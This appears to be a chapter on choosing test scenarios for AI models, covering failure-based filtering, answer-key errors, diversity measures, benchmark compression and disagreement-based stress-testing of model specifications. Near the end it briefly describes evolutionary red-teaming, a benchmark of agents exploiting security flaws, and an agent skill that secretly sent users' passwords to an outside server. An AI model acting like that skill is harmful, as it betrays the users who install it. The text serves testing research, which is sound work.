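A test built from examples that a model fails contains little of what the model already does well. Bowman and Dahl raised this objection in 2021, when researchers were increasingly building language tests from examples that current models got wrong. They argue that collecting such examples is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Filtering can remove all the examples that test a skill the task requires, because the model used for filtering has mastered that skill, and the remaining examples tend to be less varied.

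A developer who relies on the selected scenarios could release a later model without noticing that it has lost one of those skills. Suppose a new version of model A fails on 10% of routine requests instead of 1%. Its failure rate in real use rises from 1.8% to 10.4%, because 95% of real requests are routine. On the 54 selected scenarios, its expected failure rate rises only from 31.6% to 33.0%, which is well within the noise of a single run.

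Searching for new failures near old ones can narrow a test further. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures works because failures tend to cluster, but testers then use their runs on the kinds of failure they already know. They may never find a different kind in a part of the pool where nobody has yet seen the model fail.

Bowman and Dahl also worry that building a test from one model's failures would encourage researchers to build models that are "different without being better". If a reference model fails on 10% of a large pool of questions, and a rival fails equally often but on unrelated questions, then the rival will fail about 10% of a test made from the reference model's failures, while the reference model will do very badly. The rival's own weaknesses are mostly missing from the test, because the reference model passed those questions. Researchers could climb a leaderboard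 this way by, for instance, deliberately avoiding the reference model's training data.

Bowman and Dahl argue this point but don't measure how often it happens. Using several reference models, as Humanity's Last Exam did, should weaken the incentive, because the test then depends less on the peculiarities of any one model. But the test still leaves out the skills that all of them share. Bowman and Dahl recommend keeping a conventional benchmark for frequent use, and suggest that periodic competitions could accompany it to compare how hard it is to find valid examples on which each of several systems fails. Testers who choose scenarios on which models fail can similarly run a separate set of ordinary tasks alongside them.

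### Wrong answer keys and disputed verdicts

Choosing scenarios on which models fail also selects for mistakes in the test itself. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question is included.

Keeping only the questions that models fail can turn a small error rate in the pool into a large one in the test. Suppose 3% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models are marked wrong on all of these. If the models also fail on 15% of the questions with correct keys, about 17% of the selected questions have a wrong key. With better models, which fail on only 5% of the questions with correct keys, the share rises to about 38%. Questions selected with stronger models therefore need more careful checking.

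Questions that need specialists are hard to check. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After release, the organisers invited the public to report errors. They also audited two samples of 200 questions each and revised the exam between the audits. Phan and colleagues estimate from this that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set.

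The share of disputed questions in biology, chemistry and health was about 18% when several reviewers looked at each question and the question's author could reply. It was 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Some dissenters had missed a decades-old paper or other evidence that supported the official answer, so a disputed question isn't always wrong.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with the help of outside experts and models. It confirmed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions may concern only the worked solution, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answer keys. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong.

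These gains suggest that many of the apparent failures came from errors in the exam. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the checkers used models' answers as supporting evidence, which could have biased some corrections towards those answers. They also don't prove that the filter caused the errors, since very hard questions are error-prone anyway and nobody audited the rejected questions for comparison. But a filter that keeps questions on which models are marked wrong will favour flawed questions in any pool that contains them.

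Tests of behaviour use judges instead of an answer key, but judges make mistakes too. In the AIRBench experiment, a person scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and disagreed with about 19% of its verdicts of failure. Larsen found that a judge can also label identical responses differently. For each of 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 7B had given exactly the same response five times at temperature 0, and in nine of these cases the judge did not give all five copies the same label.

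Testers who keep every scenario with at least one failure will keep some only because the judge made a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses and testers run each scenario 150 times, it will flag at least one response in 78% of the scenarios on which the model never fails.

Scenarios can also rank high because people disagree about what the model should do. In Larsen's data, 89.3% of the 112 requests concerning copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses received the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen attributes this to uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. A tester who kept the requests with the most compliance would keep many of the copyright requests, and the test would then largely measure the judge's standard for copyright requests.

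Testers can limit the damage by having people review the chosen scenarios, starting with the most suspicious ones, before anyone reports a score. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or its answer, so if several models confidently give the same "wrong" answer, a specialist should check that answer key first.

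## Choosing scenarios that differ from one another

A test built from scenarios that models failed can consist largely of one problem in many versions. Choosing scenarios that differ from one another guards against this, often without any model runs. But scenarios can differ in topic, in wording, in how models respond to them and in the faults they expose, and a set that varies in one of these ways can still be narrow in another.

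### Ways to measure diversity

The simplest approach is to sort the pool into categories and set a quota for each. A common measure of the result is evenness. If there are *K* categories and category *k* holds a share *p*ₖ of the scenarios, then

evenness = −Σ *p*ₖ × ln *p*ₖ ÷ ln *K*

Evenness is 1 when all categories are equally large and 0 when one category holds everything. In the example pool, where 800 of the 1,000 scenarios are routine requests, it is 0.49. If a tester selects 20 scenarios of each type, the selected set has an evenness of 1. The measure is only as good as the list of categories, because it counts two scenarios in the same category as alike, however different they are.

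Testers can also compare scenarios without such a list by using text embeddings. An embedding is a series of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Testers can then calculate the distance between any two scenarios. However, a small change in wording may barely change the embedding even if it matters a great deal. For example, replacing "after" with "before" in "Delete the originals after checking the copies" turns a sensible instruction into a dangerous one.

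Testers can also compare models' results on different questions. Two questions are redundant in this sense if exactly the same models pass each, even if one is about chemistry and the other about law. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) measures redundancy by mutual information, which is how much knowing the result on one question reduces uncertainty about the result on another. For pass-or-fail results, it ranges from zero, when the two results are unrelated, to one bit, when half the models pass both questions and the other half fail both. Calculating it requires results from many earlier models on every question.

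The last measure is the number of distinct kinds of failure that a test finds. Testers usually cluster similar failures and count each cluster as one fault. This measure comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but it is available only after the test and depends on how finely the testers divide the failures.

These measures can give different results for the same set. In *Visualizing test diversity to support test optimisation*, de Oliveira Neto, Feldt and colleagues (2018) studied thousands of conventional software tests that testers at a large Swedish retailer had written in ordinary language and carried out by hand. The researchers compared the text of each test's name, its steps and the requirements it was meant to check. In the largest project, with 3,248 tests, the names and steps were varied, but a large share of the requirements fell into one cluster. Failures appeared earlier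 than in a random order when tests with dissimilar names or steps were run first, but not when tests with dissimilar requirements were.

### What a diverse set of labels can hide

Labels can also differ more than the scenarios they describe. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests how well AI agents can find and exploit security flaws in simulated computer systems. The benchmark draws on 109 source flaws, each tagged with one of nine categories. The categories contain 34, 13, 12, 10, 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 flaws.

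The benchmark's rules freeze admissions to any category that exceeds 40% of the total. The largest of the nine categories has 31.2%, so all are within the cap. The evenness is 0.925. Wan also gives the sum of the squared shares, 0.160, which is the chance that two flaws drawn at random (with replacement) are in the same category. A set divided equally among six categories would have about the same value.

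The collection is diverse by these figures, but Wan warns that they describe tags, not what the simulated systems execute. A check of the code led to the withdrawal of seven of the original 88 topics. All seven had passed the tag-based admission rules, but some lacked the mechanism their label named. Evenness was slightly higher before the withdrawal, at 0.932, so the unsound topics had made the benchmark look more diverse.

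The number of scenarios is an even weaker guide to diversity. VAST has 1,387 scenarios, but they are variants of 81 topics, and changing the industry or the names in the simulated system does not create a new kind of flaw. Testers who report diversity by category should therefore run a few scenarios from each category and check that they test what the label describes.

### Greedy k-center selection

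A widely used rule for choosing by distance is greedy k-center selection. The tester starts with one scenario and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen, measuring each scenario's distance to its nearest chosen neighbour. The aim is to leave no scenario in the pool far from the test set.

Suppose six scenarios lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20, and a tester wants three of them, starting with 0. The tester adds 20 next because it is farthest from 0. The scenarios at 1, 2 and 3 are all within 3 of 0, while the one at 10 is 10 away from both chosen scenarios, so the tester adds 10.

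Suppose a model fails only at 10 and 20. Its failure rate is 33% in the pool but 67% in the subset, even though nobody selected for failure, because the rule favours isolated scenarios and the model happens to fail on those. If it had failed only at 2 and 3, the subset would have shown no failures.

This bias doesn't depend on the starting point, because the scenarios at 10 and 20 end up in the set whichever of the six the tester starts with. If the tester picks the start at random, those two have a 100% chance of being included, the scenario at 0 has a 50% chance, and those at 1, 2 and 3 each have a 17% chance. In a simple random draw of three, every scenario would have a 50% chance.

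Weights can sometimes correct the failure rate. The scenario at 0 stands in for the four at 0 to 3, so the tester can count it four times and the other two once each. With failures at 10 and 20, the weighted rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%, the same as in the pool. If the failures were at 2 and 3 instead, the weighted rate would still be zero. The correction works only if scenarios close together produce similar results.

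An alternative called facility location selects the set most similar to the pool as a whole. A set's score is the sum, over every scenario in the pool, of the similarity to the nearest chosen one. A single outlier contributes only one term to this sum. Suppose there are ten scenarios at each of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and still only one at 10 and one at 20. Greedy k-center selection again returns 0, 20 and 10. If similarity falls linearly with distance, the best set under facility location has two scenarios between 0 and 3, plus the one at 20. If the model fails only the scenarios at 10 and 20, its failure rate is 4.8% in the pool, 33% in the facility-location set and 67% in the k-center set.

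Testers can also weight the distances by how much models disagree on a scenario, which brings failure back into the choice.

### Do diverse tests find more faults?

Overstating the failure rate doesn't matter if the purpose is to find as many different faults as possible. Diverse inputs suit this purpose because similar ones tend to fail for the same reason, so testing many of them wastes effort.

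Early support came from research on image classifiers. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) compared diversity measures with neuron coverage, the extent to which a test activates a network's internal units. They used four image datasets and five networks, and counted each cluster of similar misclassifications as a fault.

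The most successful measure was geometric diversity. A separate network turns each image into a row of numbers describing its features, and the rows form a matrix *V*. The diversity of the set is then

*G* = det(*V* × *V*ᵀ)

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two rows of length 1, this equals 1 minus the square of their cosine similarity. Two images with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, while two with a similarity of 0.1 score 0.99. Duplicates score zero.

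Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that test sets with higher geometric diversity tended to expose more faults, while neuron coverage did not correlate with faults on natural images. These results are evidence only of an association, because the researchers did not test a procedure for selecting tests. Some of the association between diversity and faults may also come from their method, because they used image features both to score diversity and to cluster faults.

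More recently, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, used a program to search for diverse failures in models that interpret camera images of a car's interior. The program rendered scenes with different drivers, luggage, child seats and lighting, then repeatedly altered and recombined those that scored best. A scene scored well if the model got it wrong and it differed from earlier scenes. For comparison, the researchers also generated scenes at random. They grouped the failing scenes into clusters and calculated the share of clusters each method reached.

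| Task and model | Clusters reached by the search | Clusters reached by random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% |
| Captions, GPT-5 | 83% | 38% |
| Captions, MoonDream2 | 79% | 74% |
| Questions, all three of these models | 100% | 100% |
| Questions, two BMW prototypes | 96% and 98% | 96% and 95% |

The search reached up to 3.6 times as many clusters as random testing when the models had to write captions, but practically no more when they had to answer fixed questions about the scene.

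The number of failures probably explains much of this difference. In the question task, a single wrong answer made a scene count as a failure, so even random testing produced about 200 failing scenes per run for Gemini, enough to reach every cluster. In the caption task, random testing produced only about 113 scenes per run for Gemini. Between 4% and 28% of them, or roughly 5 to 31 scenes, failed at the pass marks just below and above the one the researchers chose. The search produced about 32 to 97 failures.

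A method that finds more failures will usually find them in more clusters, even if it does nothing to make them differ. Because the search rewarded both failure and difference, the experiment can't show how much the reward for difference contributed. A fairer test of diversity would take equal numbers of failures from both methods and count the clusters in each set.

Selecting for diversity also adds little when the pool is already varied. De Oliveira Neto and colleagues found that random selection usually avoided redundant tests just as well, particularly when testers chose only a few tests from a varied collection. Comparing every pair of scenarios is most worthwhile for pools with many near-duplicates, such as those a model has generated from templates.

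### Can a small, carefully chosen subset replace the full test?

Large benchmarks are expensive to run, so researchers have looked for small subsets that predict a model's score on the whole benchmark, a task known as benchmark compression. The 2026 survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* groups methods that use a fixed subset by the information they rely on. Some use only a sampling rule or the content of the questions, others use the results of earlier models, and others use a signal that is easy to obtain from the model under test.

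Random sampling competes well with all of these methods. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 70 benchmarks, keeping between 2% and 50% of the questions. The table shows results for the 44 text benchmarks, given as the average gap in percentage points between a model's score on the subset and its score on the full benchmark. ZipBench, TinyBenchmarks and Anchor Points group questions into clusters and keep representatives of each. BestRand is the researchers' own method.

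| Share of questions kept | Random | BestRand | ZipBench | TinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The errors are larger on the ten agent benchmarks, where the score on a random 10% of the tasks differs from the full score by 5.5 points on average.

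Random draws do occasionally go badly wrong. A draw may contain too many easy questions, and since models tend to find the same questions easy, all their scores then rise together. Ling and colleagues calculate the typical size of this shared shift as

*s* = *c* × *σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *M*)

Here *M* is the number of models, *σ* is the standard deviation of a model's results across questions, and *ρ* is the average correlation between two models' results. For a draw of *k* questions out of *N*, the factor *c* is the square root of (*N* − *k*) ÷ (*k* × (*N* − 1)).

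Suppose a tester draws 100 questions from 1,000, the models get about half of them right (*σ* = 0.5), and the correlation is 0.3. Then *c* is 0.095, and even with a very large number of models, the shared shift is typically about 2.6 percentage points. In roughly one draw out of 20, it exceeds five points. But a shift that affects all models equally leaves their order unchanged, so such a draw distorts the scores more than the ranking.

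BestRand is designed to avoid these bad draws. To choose 100 questions, it first draws 400 at random and runs five inexpensive models on them. It then draws 128 candidate sets of 100 from the 400 and keeps the set on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on all 400. The selection is still mostly random, with a check that the subset is not unusually easy or hard.

Random sampling compares less favourably with other methods when testers need a tiny subset of a very mixed collection. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 61,000 prompts from 35 benchmarks and used subsets of 70 to 200 prompts to predict the scores of 18 models. With 200 prompts, random selection missed the overall score by 7.9% of its value on average, and facility location missed it by 5.3%. For a model with a true score of 60%, the errors are about 4.7 and 3.2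 points.

Greedy k-center selection on the same text embeddings had an error of 10.6%, and it was also worse than random selection with 80, 120 and 160 prompts. So a diverse subset can predict the full score better or worse than a random one, depending on whether the selection rule favours typical scenarios or outliers. Choosing the hardest prompts was far worse than either, with an error of about 68%.

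Facility location had some advantages in this comparison. Its main version treated prompts from different benchmarks as completely dissimilar, which favors selections that cover all 35 benchmarks. A version without this feature also beat random selection, but Yao and colleagues did not compare it with a random draw with a quota for each benchmark. They also tuned one setting of the method on the results of 12 models, although the selection used only the prompts.

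An overall score can look accurate because errors in different areas cancel out. Yao and colleagues measured the error separately for areas such as coding and mathematics, then averaged the results. With 200 prompts, the average error was 17.4% for random selection, 15.0% for k-center and 11.3% for facility location. K-center beat random selection on this measure only at 200 prompts, the largest of the four sizes.

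In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter form of diversity. They linked every pair of prompts with similar embeddings, then looked for the largest set with no linked pairs. On four benchmarks and 66 models, they could remove 64–82% of the prompts and still get a model ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.97–0.98 with the full one. Random subsets of the same size matched the full ranking slightly better on average.

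Their method does change the mix of subjects. It kept 281 of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The share of mathematics questions fell from 12.5% to 6.4%, while the share of biology questions rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. A biology question was therefore about four times as likely to be kept as a mathematics question. This suits a tester who wants balanced coverage, but a model that is good at biology and bad at mathematics will score higher on the subset than on the full benchmark. Kjorvezir and colleagues also found that prompts with similar embeddings tend to share a category and a level of difficulty, but are not interchangeable.

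Past results help most when there are plenty of them and the new model resembles the old ones. Bowyer and colleagues choose questions whose results are strongly related to models' overall scores but not to one another. They fit a formula that predicts a model's full score from its answers to them. With results from 30 earlier models and 5%, 10% or 15% of the questions, their method predicted scores on pass-or-fail benchmarks more accurately than random sampling and several established methods.

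On ARC-C, a set of science questions, the typical error was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for random sampling. The researchers measured these errors on the same models they used to fit the formula, so errors on new models will be larger. The formula also tends to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models that are much better or worse than the earlier ones, because such a model may pass or fail every question.

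Ling and colleagues tested what happens when new models differ from the earlier ones, for example because they are more recent or come from another developer. In all five comparisons, the methods that had learned from earlier results did worse than random sampling. They did not test Bowyer and colleagues' method, but it also relies on earlier models and so is exposed to the same problem. A subset fitted to past results can save a lot of money for a developer comparing successive versions of one model, but a random draw, preferably with a quota for each category, is safer for a new model that may behave differently.

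### Why diverse benchmarks give less stable rankings

Diversity has another cost when testers combine many tasks into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare such a benchmark to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. They call a benchmark diverse if its tasks rank the models differently. With *n* tasks and *m* models, their measure is

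diversity = 1 − 12 × *S* ÷ (*n*² × (*m*³ − *m*))

Each model's total is the sum of its ranks over all tasks, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. The diversity is 0 if the models rank in the same order on every task and close to 1 if the rankings are random.

They give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called X, Y and Z. The order is X, Y, Z on four tasks, Y, Z, X on three, and Z, X, Y on two. The models' ranks add up to 17, 17 and 20 respectively, so *S* is 6 and the diversity is 0.96. Some benchmarks rank models by how often they beat a rival on a task. By that measure X and Y tie, with 10 wins each in 18 comparisons.

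Now suppose we add a fourth model, which loses to Y on all nine tasks but beats X on three. X has now won 16 of its 27 contests and Y has won 19 of its 27, so Y takes the lead, even though the order of X, Y and Z has not changed on any task. Their overall order depends on which other models take part.

Benchmarks that average scores have a similar weakness. In the example pool, model A fails 20.3% of the time and model B 23% when each type of scenario has equal weight. Suppose the judge becomes unreliable on misleading documents and decides half of those cases by coin toss. A's expected failure rate on that type rises from 20% to 35%, and B's falls from 60% to 55%. This was the only type where A had a large lead, and the noise cuts that lead from 40 points to 20. The other types are unaffected, so the overall failure rates become 24% for A and 21.8% for B, which puts B ahead even though A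 is still better on misleading documents.

Zhang and Hardt applied changes of this kind to seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more diverse a benchmark was, the more its ranking could change. No benchmark combined diversity and stability better than a straight-line trade-off between one whose tasks all rank the models the same way and one that ranks them at random. This fits the general formula for failure rates, in which changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if some tasks rank them differently from others.

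Developers can exploit this instability. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses the same comparison with voting to analyse training on a benchmark's own data, which it treats as manipulation of the overall ranking. A diverse set of tasks is still useful for learning where each model is strong or weak, and testers can avoid the instability by reporting each task's results separately.

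## Combining failure and diversity in one rule

Testers often combine failure and diversity in one rule because neither is enough alone. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that attack-writing programs that maximise a single harmfulness score can keep returning to one successful family of attacks. Selecting for diversity alone can produce many scenarios that every model passes.

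### Three ways to combine them

Suppose seven scenarios lie on a line, where distance stands for difference in content, and a tester wants three of them.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 90% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 5% | 2% |

The scenarios at 0, 1 and 2 are versions of one problem. Those at 8 and 13 are two other problems, and the model nearly always passes both.

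The tester can first filter scenarios by failure rate and then select ones that are far apart. With a threshold of 50%, only the scenarios at 0, 1, 2 and 8 remain. Greedy k-center selection starts at 0, then adds 8, the farthest scenario, and then 2. The model often fails each of these three scenarios, but the filter has removed the problem at 13, and 2, a near-copy of 0, takes its place.

Another way is to multiply each scenario's distance from its nearest chosen neighbour by its failure probability. If the tester starts at 0 again, the scenario at 13 scores 13 × 40% = 5.2 and is chosen just ahead of the one at 8, which scores 4.8. The scenario at 8 comes next, so the set contains all three problems. But a large enough distance can outweigh a low failure probability. If the pool also had a scenario at 300 that the model failed 2% of the time, it would score 6 and be chosen before the scenarios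 at 8 and 13.

The third way is to keep the worst case in each category. The search algorithm MAP-Elites works similarly. It divides the possible solutions into the cells of a grid and stores the best one found for each cell. If the categories here are 0–9, 10–19 and 20–30, the tester keeps the scenarios at 0, 13 and 30. The scenario at 8 is dropped because the one at 0 is worse and in the same category, while the scenario at 30 is kept because it is the only one in its category.

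| Selection rule | Scenarios chosen | Average failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Failure alone | 0, 1, 2 | 83% |
| Distance alone, starting at 0 | 0, 30, 15 | 32% |
| Filter, then spread out | 0, 8, 2 | 77% |
| Distance weighted by failure | 0, 13, 8 | 63% |
| Worst case in each category | 0, 13, 30 | 44% |

The average over all seven scenarios is 51%, and none of the five sets has the same average. When a rule chooses scenarios based on failure, the result is not an estimate of how often the model fails, even if the rule also accounts for diversity.

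In practice, testers know only estimated failure probabilities, so they still need fresh runs to avoid regression to the mean. The problem is especially likely when they keep the worst case from a large category. In the example pool from the beginning, model A fails 10% of the time on each of 120 ambiguous instructions. If a tester runs each instruction five times and keeps the one with the most failures, there is about a 64% chance that model A failed on it at least three times, an apparent failure rate of 60% or more.

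The choice of categories matters too. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits two companies' written rules for their models into separate testable statements, 205 for Anthropic and 197 for OpenAI. A tester could use these statements as categories and look for the worst violation of each. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead search for categories of user query that lead a model to break its rules and are broad enough that real users are likely to send such queries.

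### Looking for faults in a model specification

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for situations where a specification contradicts itself or leaves the right answer open. They combined a filter with weighted distances, but used disagreement between models in place of failure.

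To build the pool, the researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three models write user requests that brought the two values in each pair into conflict. For every request, the models also wrote two versions in which the user strongly favours one of the values. In one scenario, the user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete outputs, more than 410,000 scenarios remained. Genuine biological and chemical dangers are underrepresented because safety measures blocked many requests to write scenarios about them.

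Twelve models then responded to the scenarios: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each scenario and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers used a model to place every actual response on both scales. The disagreement score of a scenario is

*D* = max(SD₁, SD₂)

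where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' positions on the two scales. Suppose five models score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 1 on following the user's instructions, and 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 on the other value. The standard deviations are about 2.3 and 0.5, so *D* is 2.3.

Zhang and colleagues kept scenarios with a score of at least 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. The score rises more when the models split into groups than when one model differs from the rest. If eleven of twelve models have the same position, the twelfth must be six points away for the score to reach 1.5. The researchers therefore searched separately for outliers, meaning responses at least four points away from those of at least nine other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers.

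To remove near-duplicates, the researchers used a weighted form of greedy k-center selection, which multiplies the distances between text embeddings by the disagreement scores. Among similar scenarios, it therefore tends to keep the ones the models disagree on most. The researchers preferred k-center to facility location because k-center includes outliers. This left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement among all twelve models and 26,295 with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models.

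The researchers next checked whether the OpenAI models' responses complied with OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one publicly available at the time. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole specification and classified each response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers flagged a response if at least two judges classified it as non-compliant or ambiguous. They drew 1,000 scenarios at random from the whole pool and from each of the two selected sets.

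| Source of the 1,000 scenarios | At least one OpenAI model flagged | All five flagged | All five as a share of scenarios with any flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 23.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

### Does disagreement reveal a faulty specification?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that high disagreement "strongly predicts" problems in the specification, and *Mind the Gap* (2026), a later paper on models' stated and revealed preferences, repeats the claim. The 82.1% figure does little to support it. If one model complies with a request and another refuses, even a perfectly clear specification will often rule out one of those responses. High disagreement therefore almost guarantees that some model is flagged, whether the fault lies in the specification or in the model.

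The figures for all five models are better evidence. When responses differ widely, a clear specification should usually allow at least one, so if all five are flagged, that suggests no response could satisfy it. In one such scenario, helping would break the safety rules, and refusing would break the instruction to assume good intentions. The increase from 1.1% to 5.1%, or from 11 scenarios to 51, is also too large to be due to chance.

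But the last column of the table, calculated from the other two, weakens this argument. Among scenarios with at least one flag, the share in which all five models were flagged rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%, which could easily be chance. Selecting for disagreement mostly found scenarios where flags of every kind are more common, possibly because wording that leans heavily towards one value may lead to both disagreement and violations. In the study's defence, if the specification is clear, wide disagreement should make flags for all five models less common, yet their share did not fall.

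The comparison also varies diversity along with disagreement. The researchers removed near-duplicates only from the high-disagreement sets, not the whole pool, and their method favours unusual scenarios, which may be harder for any specification to cover. A further test largely avoids this problem by comparing scenarios within the OpenAI set, where all five models had flags in 0.7% of the scenarios with the lowest disagreement and 9.7% of those with the highest.

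These figures depend heavily on the judges. Over 5,000 responses, two judges gave the same verdict about 72% of the time on average. Given how often each of them flagged a response, they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

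A kappa of 0.42 indicates only moderate agreement. If a flag from any one judge had been enough, the figure would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7%.

Zhang and colleagues treat the judges' disagreements as further evidence that the specification is ambiguous. For example, the judges disagreed about whether a home-school science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change violates the requirement to be factual. The researchers checked such cases and attribute most of them to different readings of the specification, not to mistakes. That supports their view, but it also makes the count of violations less certain.

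The researchers also see a fault when models disagree and the judges pass all the responses. In one scenario, a user in danger asks how to build weapons for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested legal ways to stay safe. The researchers conclude that the specification lacks the detail needed to distinguish better responses from worse ones. However, a developer may want to leave such choices open. If both five flags and no flags count as signs of a fault, few results could count against the theory.

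Looking for disagreement also misses faults that all the models share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this broke the specification's rule against treating topics as off limits. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a way of testing models for particular applications, argues that disagreement is strong evidence that something is worth investigating, but agreement is weak evidence that the models are right, because they share training data and defaults.

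Selecting for disagreement is therefore a good way to find scenarios for people to read, and in this study reading them revealed real contradictions. Selecting this way doesn't show how many faults the specification has or how often users run into them.

### Criticality and diversity in driving tests

Engineers who test self-driving cars have dealt with the same two criteria for longer. They call a scenario critical if it could lead to harm. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 on ways to find such scenarios. It distinguishes scenarios that are critical for one particular system from those that are critical for most, such as heavy fog for systems that rely on cameras. Most of the papers looked for the first kind, which is similar to selecting scenarios with a single reference model. A few tests of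 image recognition used disagreement, counting the cases in which several similar networks gave different outputs for the same picture.

The review separates three meanings of coverage. The first is how much of the space of possible scenarios the testers explored, and the second is what share of all critical scenarios they found. The third is how many of the system's underlying weaknesses they found, together with the conditions that trigger them. Zhang, Tao and colleagues consider the third the most important, but only the first is easy to measure. Many of the papers ignored coverage, including most of those that searched for dangerous sequences of movements, and papers on camera images rarely discussed it.

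More recent work tries to optimise both criteria. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) counts a scenario as critical if the agent fails its task or exceeds the permitted number of attempts. Its program divides the space of scenarios into regions. While it keeps finding failures, it makes small changes to promising scenarios. When failures become rare, it moves to regions it has not yet tested, and a setting called *α* controls how often it chooses one next to a region with many failures.

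They compared the program with an earlier method, MDPFuzz, on five agents, including a walking robot and two simulated cars. The program found 56% more critical scenarios on average. One of the cars, with an increase of 183%, raised that average considerably. The increase for each of the other four agents was between 20% and 31%.

The researchers also tried random testing on three of the agents. It found the fewest critical scenarios for all three, but covered the most regions for two of them.

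| Agent | Regions covered by random testing | By MDPFuzz | By DiCriTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 303 | 98 | 135 |
| Group navigation | 783 | 473 | 645 |
| Walking robot | 110 | 123 | 151 |

On the aircraft task, Chu and colleagues' program found 973 critical scenarios, about 2.7 times as many as random testing, but covered fewer than half as many regions. A tester who wants many failures to study would prefer the program, but a tester who wants to know where the agent might fail has reason to run random tests as well.

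The researchers also varied *α* on this task. With *α* at 0.8, the program found 973 critical scenarios in 135 regions, and with *α* at 1 it found 820 in 150 regions. To choose between the settings, they used a score that gives 50% of the weight to the number of critical scenarios, 20% to coverage and the rest to two other measures of diversity. *α* = 0.8 scored 0.66 and *α* = 1 scored 0.64. If they had moved ten percentage points of weight from the number of critical scenarios to coverage, *α* = 1 would have scored higher, by about 0.68 to 0.63. Any rule that combines failure and diversity involves a choice, explicit or implicit, about how much weight to give each.

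### Severe and varied cases as illustrations

Researchers also combine severity and variety when they pick examples for a report. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to give an AI agent new abilities. An automated scan of 31,132 skills from two online marketplaces flagged 8,126 (26.1%) for at least one potentially dangerous pattern.

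To find cases worth describing in detail, the researchers first filtered by severity. A skill had to contain a high-severity pattern, the classifier's confidence had to be at least 0.8, and the skill had to show at least two of four categories of problem. This left 87 skills, or 1.1% of those flagged. From these, they chose three that had real users, made clear examples and differed in their main problem:

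- A cloud backup tool with 2,847 downloads secretly sent passwords and access keys to an outside server.
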